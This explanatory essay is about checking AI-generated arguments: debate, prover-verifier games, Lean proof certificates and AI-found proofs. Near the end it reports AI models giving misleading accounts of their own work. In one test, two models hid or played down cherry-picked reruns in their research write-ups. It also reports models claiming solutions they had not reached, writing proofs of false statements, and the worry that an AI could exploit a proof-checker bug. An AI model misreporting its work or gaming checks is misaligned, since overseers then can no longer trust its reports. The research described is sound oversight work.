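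In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. Before this training, the model started with Shawna's age and then gave her father's. After five rounds, it first stated Aliya's age, then worked out Shawna's as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45. One of the deliberately wrong solutions gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Its arithmetic is correct and its layout is just as tidy, but a reader can find the error by comparing one line with the problem.

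Over successive rounds, the prover's solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, people could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions, so the training mainly prevented the loss of clarity that came from rewarding correct answers alone. It also improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

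The human evidence is fairly strong. In the main study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The method needs known answers. In one variation, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary preference training. The verifiers, which still learned from known answers, became harder to fool, but people did not clearly get better at checking. The result for people comes from a small pilot in which ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. An answer key also covers only the final answer, so it doesn't catch Miracle Steps.

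The verifier's ability matters too. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable and led to garbled solutions. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues say other training settings might have fixed either problem.

They also suggested a way to avoid the tax, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops that idea. One model is trained only to solve problems, and a second learns to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The researchers report stable training without a loss of accuracy. Like Claude's account of carrying the one, the translation can be useful without describing how the first model found its answer.

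### An error that neither side can find

Debate and checkable solutions both assume that somebody can find the flaw in a bad argument, but in a long argument perhaps nobody can. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a judge has time to check ten. If one step is wrong and the opponent knows which, the judge needs to check only that step. If the opponent doesn't know, ten random checks will miss the error 90% of the time. Finding ten good steps is then almost no evidence that the argument is sound, because it is only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 times as likely with a sound argument as with a flawed one. If flawed arguments always had 30 wrong steps, finding ten good ones would be strong evidence, because it would be about 44 times as likely with a sound argument.

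A dishonest debater can exploit this. A computer can prove that certain very large numbers aren't prime without finding their factors. The debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none between X and its square root. The opponent knows that one of the two claims about factors must be false, but can't tell which without finding a factor, which may be far harder than proving that the number isn't prime. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and traces it to a 2020 report by Beth Barnes. In trials on physics questions, people could build dishonest arguments of this kind that looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain an error somewhere.

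One reply is to design the debate so that the honest debater has less work to do. The original theory assumed that this debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which might double with each small increase in the size of a problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that under different rules an honest debater can win with a number of steps that grows far more slowly, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can still be too many, because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that no person can judge, while the version a person could judge is too long for the system to write out. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

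In prover–estimator debate, one debater, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to say which is false. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example of the large number, the estimator could give each claim 50%. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it has no good way to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

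The honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is "stable", which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even without stability, so the risk with unstable arguments is that the judge will reject a good one, which is a safer mistake than accepting a bad one. It is still an open question whether enough important arguments are stable, and the proof can't settle it.

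The judge still has to get the small checks right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees that allow for human mistakes. They depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person makes a mistake in carrying it out. The guarantees require limits on both rates for each application, so anyone who wants to rely on them has to measure the rates first.

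## Mathematical proofs that read well and proofs that a computer checks

A judge who checks only ten of an argument's 100 steps will usually miss a single error. In mathematics, a computer can check all 100 if someone writes the proof in a language it can process. But mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary prose, which language models could imitate long before they could reliably prove anything difficult.

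### Failed proofs that claimed success

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. The contest has six proof problems, each worth seven points. On contests that ask only for a number, the leading models already did about as well as the best human contestants. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts marked every solution against a detailed scheme.

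The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always claimed to have solved it, apart from two attempts in which o3 admitted that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution, so their claims were almost no evidence that they had succeeded.

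The most common errors were gaps in logic. In one solution, Claude 3.7 showed that one quantity had to be zero, wrote "Continuing this logic", and asserted that all the others were too, which didn't follow. OpenAI's o3-mini often called an essential step trivial and skipped it. On the sixth problem, all four of Gemini's attempts cited works the graders couldn't find. Another model, QwQ, worked out that every even number solved the fifth problem but gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training with verifiable rewards, which teaches models to finish with a single answer that a program can read.

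The clarity of a solution did not indicate whether it was correct. The graders found the solutions of o3-mini and o1-pro generally clear and logical, but these models scored 0.9 and 1.2. Gemini scored about ten times as high, though its solutions were often badly presented.

Petrov and colleagues also had three models mark the solutions. These AI graders received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. Averaging the published scores shows how well each grader separated the four best models from the rest:

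| Grader | Four best models | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The experts gave the best four models more than six times as many points as the others, while o3-mini gave the two groups similar scores. It gave its own proofs 19.5 points, about 22 times what the experts gave them. Its two lowest totals went to models that tended to offer several solutions at once or present them chaotically. Petrov and colleagues suspect that this confused o3-mini, in which case it penalised disorganised presentation more than errors.

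### Proofs of false statements

A model may also write a proof of a false statement. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 problems from 2025 contests so that each asked for a proof of something plausible but false. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon whose vertices are six given points and whose sides don't cross. The answer is 89 − 45 = 44. The altered version asked models to prove that it is 40.

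GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still offered proofs of 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of 70%. The mere existence of a proof is therefore limited evidence that a statement is true. Even if GPT-5 produced a proof for every true statement, it would produce proofs only 1/0.29 ≈ 3.4 times as often for true statements as for false ones. Someone who initially gave a statement a 50% chance of being true should raise that to at most 78% after GPT-5 offers a proof, or 59% after DeepSeek-V3.1 does.

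Models "proved" false statements more often when the problems were harder. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21.5% of the time if it could solve the true one, and 47.7% of the time if it couldn't. The rates also rose, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when the conversation made it look as if the model had proposed the false statement itself. Telling models to check the statement first lowered the rate a lot in some cases, including by 34 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

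The olympiad scores soon went out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, compared with 30% for the best model a year earlier. But models still frequently claimed to prove false statements based on research papers, so their ability to prove true statements had improved faster than their ability to recognise false ones. The paper also found that, as of May 2026, models couldn't reliably use Lean, the most popular language for computer-checked proofs, on difficult research problems. By November, the strongest systems could.

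### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Doing this by hand would take too long, so mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean and a computer checks it. They can build on the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's shared library, Mathlib.

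Each theorem in Lean rests on earlier ones, and the chain ends in a few axioms. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of a proof only if a fixed rule allows it. It would reject Claude's "Continuing this logic" unless the missing reasoning were there too. The kernel has no information about how clever or confident a proof sounds, and unlike a reward model or the verifier in a prover–verifier game, it hasn't learned what good proofs tend to look like. A model trained against it therefore can't gain by imitating their appearance.

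A proof assistant's kernel accepts far fewer wrong proofs than a human reader does, but it also rejects good proofs that a person would accept if they contain even one small gap.

Until recently, this strictness made formal proofs very laborious. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and is 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

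The guarantee applies only to the statement in the code, which may differ from the one people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3.$$

The statement looks right, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as properly written, although nobody could prove it.

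A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose somebody accidentally required $n$ to be at least 3 and also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true regardless of any facts about powers, and a proof of a line or two would pass every check.

A certificate may also be for a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily think that Lean had certified the whole result.

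An expert can usually tell whether a Lean statement is right by reading it. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. The Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

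### Certified before anyone could read it

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

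Somebody who read one line per second, day and night, would need 197 days to get through it. A checking program called nanoda took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how it met four criteria that Xena had set out nine days earlier:

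1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

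The first criterion was unusually easy to meet. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before there was a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit themselves.

Lean also lets an author declare new axioms, so a file could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check and got the same result.

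The kernel is a program too, and it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen one try this unless asked to. Using several checkers reduces the risk because different people wrote them in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. But they all implement Lean's logic, and a flaw in that logic could lead all of them to accept a false proof. Breitner's checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

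None of this required anybody to find the proof convincing, or even to know its main idea.

### Knowing that and knowing why

The Lean community blog ends by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the proof. Rubinstein had already begun this work, and by 22 November he had a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. So two days after the release, mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true, but the best human-readable explanation was still incomplete. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November.

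The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture got both kinds of treatment within days. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it to find out how much faster quantum computers could be on inputs with no special structure. It concerns polynomials of degree $d$ whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable has a large influence if flipping it tends to change the value a lot. Under the conjecture, unless the polynomial is nearly constant, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of $d$, however many variables there are.

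*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains how this limits quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks at its input $T$ times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the bits of the input. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on, until the polynomial is almost constant and the answer is clear. If there is always an influential bit to look up, this doesn't take many more steps than the quantum algorithm, at least on most inputs.

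In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson wrote about in his blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. An update to the post explains that Keller and Klein retracted the proof after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Keller and Klein were experts and their proof was good enough to announce, but one wrong step invalidated it.

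The new proof came in November 2026 from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) has a complete Lean version. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it.

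Four of those experts wrote an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise the argument into four main steps and relate each to earlier work. They deliberately prove a weaker bound than the original to make the key ideas easier to see. By a proof checker's standard, the result is only a weaker theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas on another problem may find the exposition more useful than the certificate.

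People also need some understanding of a theorem to know what it implies. Soon after the announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Lean had verified a statement about polynomials, but its check didn't cover people's claims about what that statement implies.

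An exposition can still be wrong, and readers can still feel that they understand more than they do. But when the theorem has a certificate, an error in the exposition doesn't put the result in doubt. The exposition might misdescribe how the certified proof works, just as Claude misdescribed how it added numbers.

### Where no checker exists

Most explanations people ask for can't have a certificate like this, because they depend on facts about the world. A proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. In the false story about wings, air takes the same time to pass above and below the wing, and the upper path is longer, so the air above must move faster. That inference is valid, and Lean would accept it. The error is in the premise that the times are equal, which somebody has to test with moving air.

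AI research is an intermediate case, since a computer can measure how well a new training method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After adjusting for the extra time Sol's method took, its gain was 15% of the human method's. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

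Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Both recognised in their working notes that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little and drew heavily on existing work. Owen and Bye aren't sure how far this was intentional. They observe that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which makes this a case of paltering.

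Picking the best of 12 runs works like picking the most persuasive of 12 replies, so a useless method's best score will be, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above its true level. A computer did produce that score, and anyone who checked it would find it correct, but readers can't tell from the score that there were eleven other runs. The check is sound but doesn't establish the claim readers care about, as with a Lean certificate attached to the wrong theorem.

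Researchers can counter this trick by rerunning the chosen method several times and reporting the average, which would bring a useless method back to zero. They can also require a full list of runs. But someone has to think of each check, and Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to carefully review all of an AI's research. Other subjects allow fewer checks. A historian can't rerun the French Revolution to see whether bread prices caused it, and a patient who wonders whether a pill cured a headache can't repeat the same week without it.
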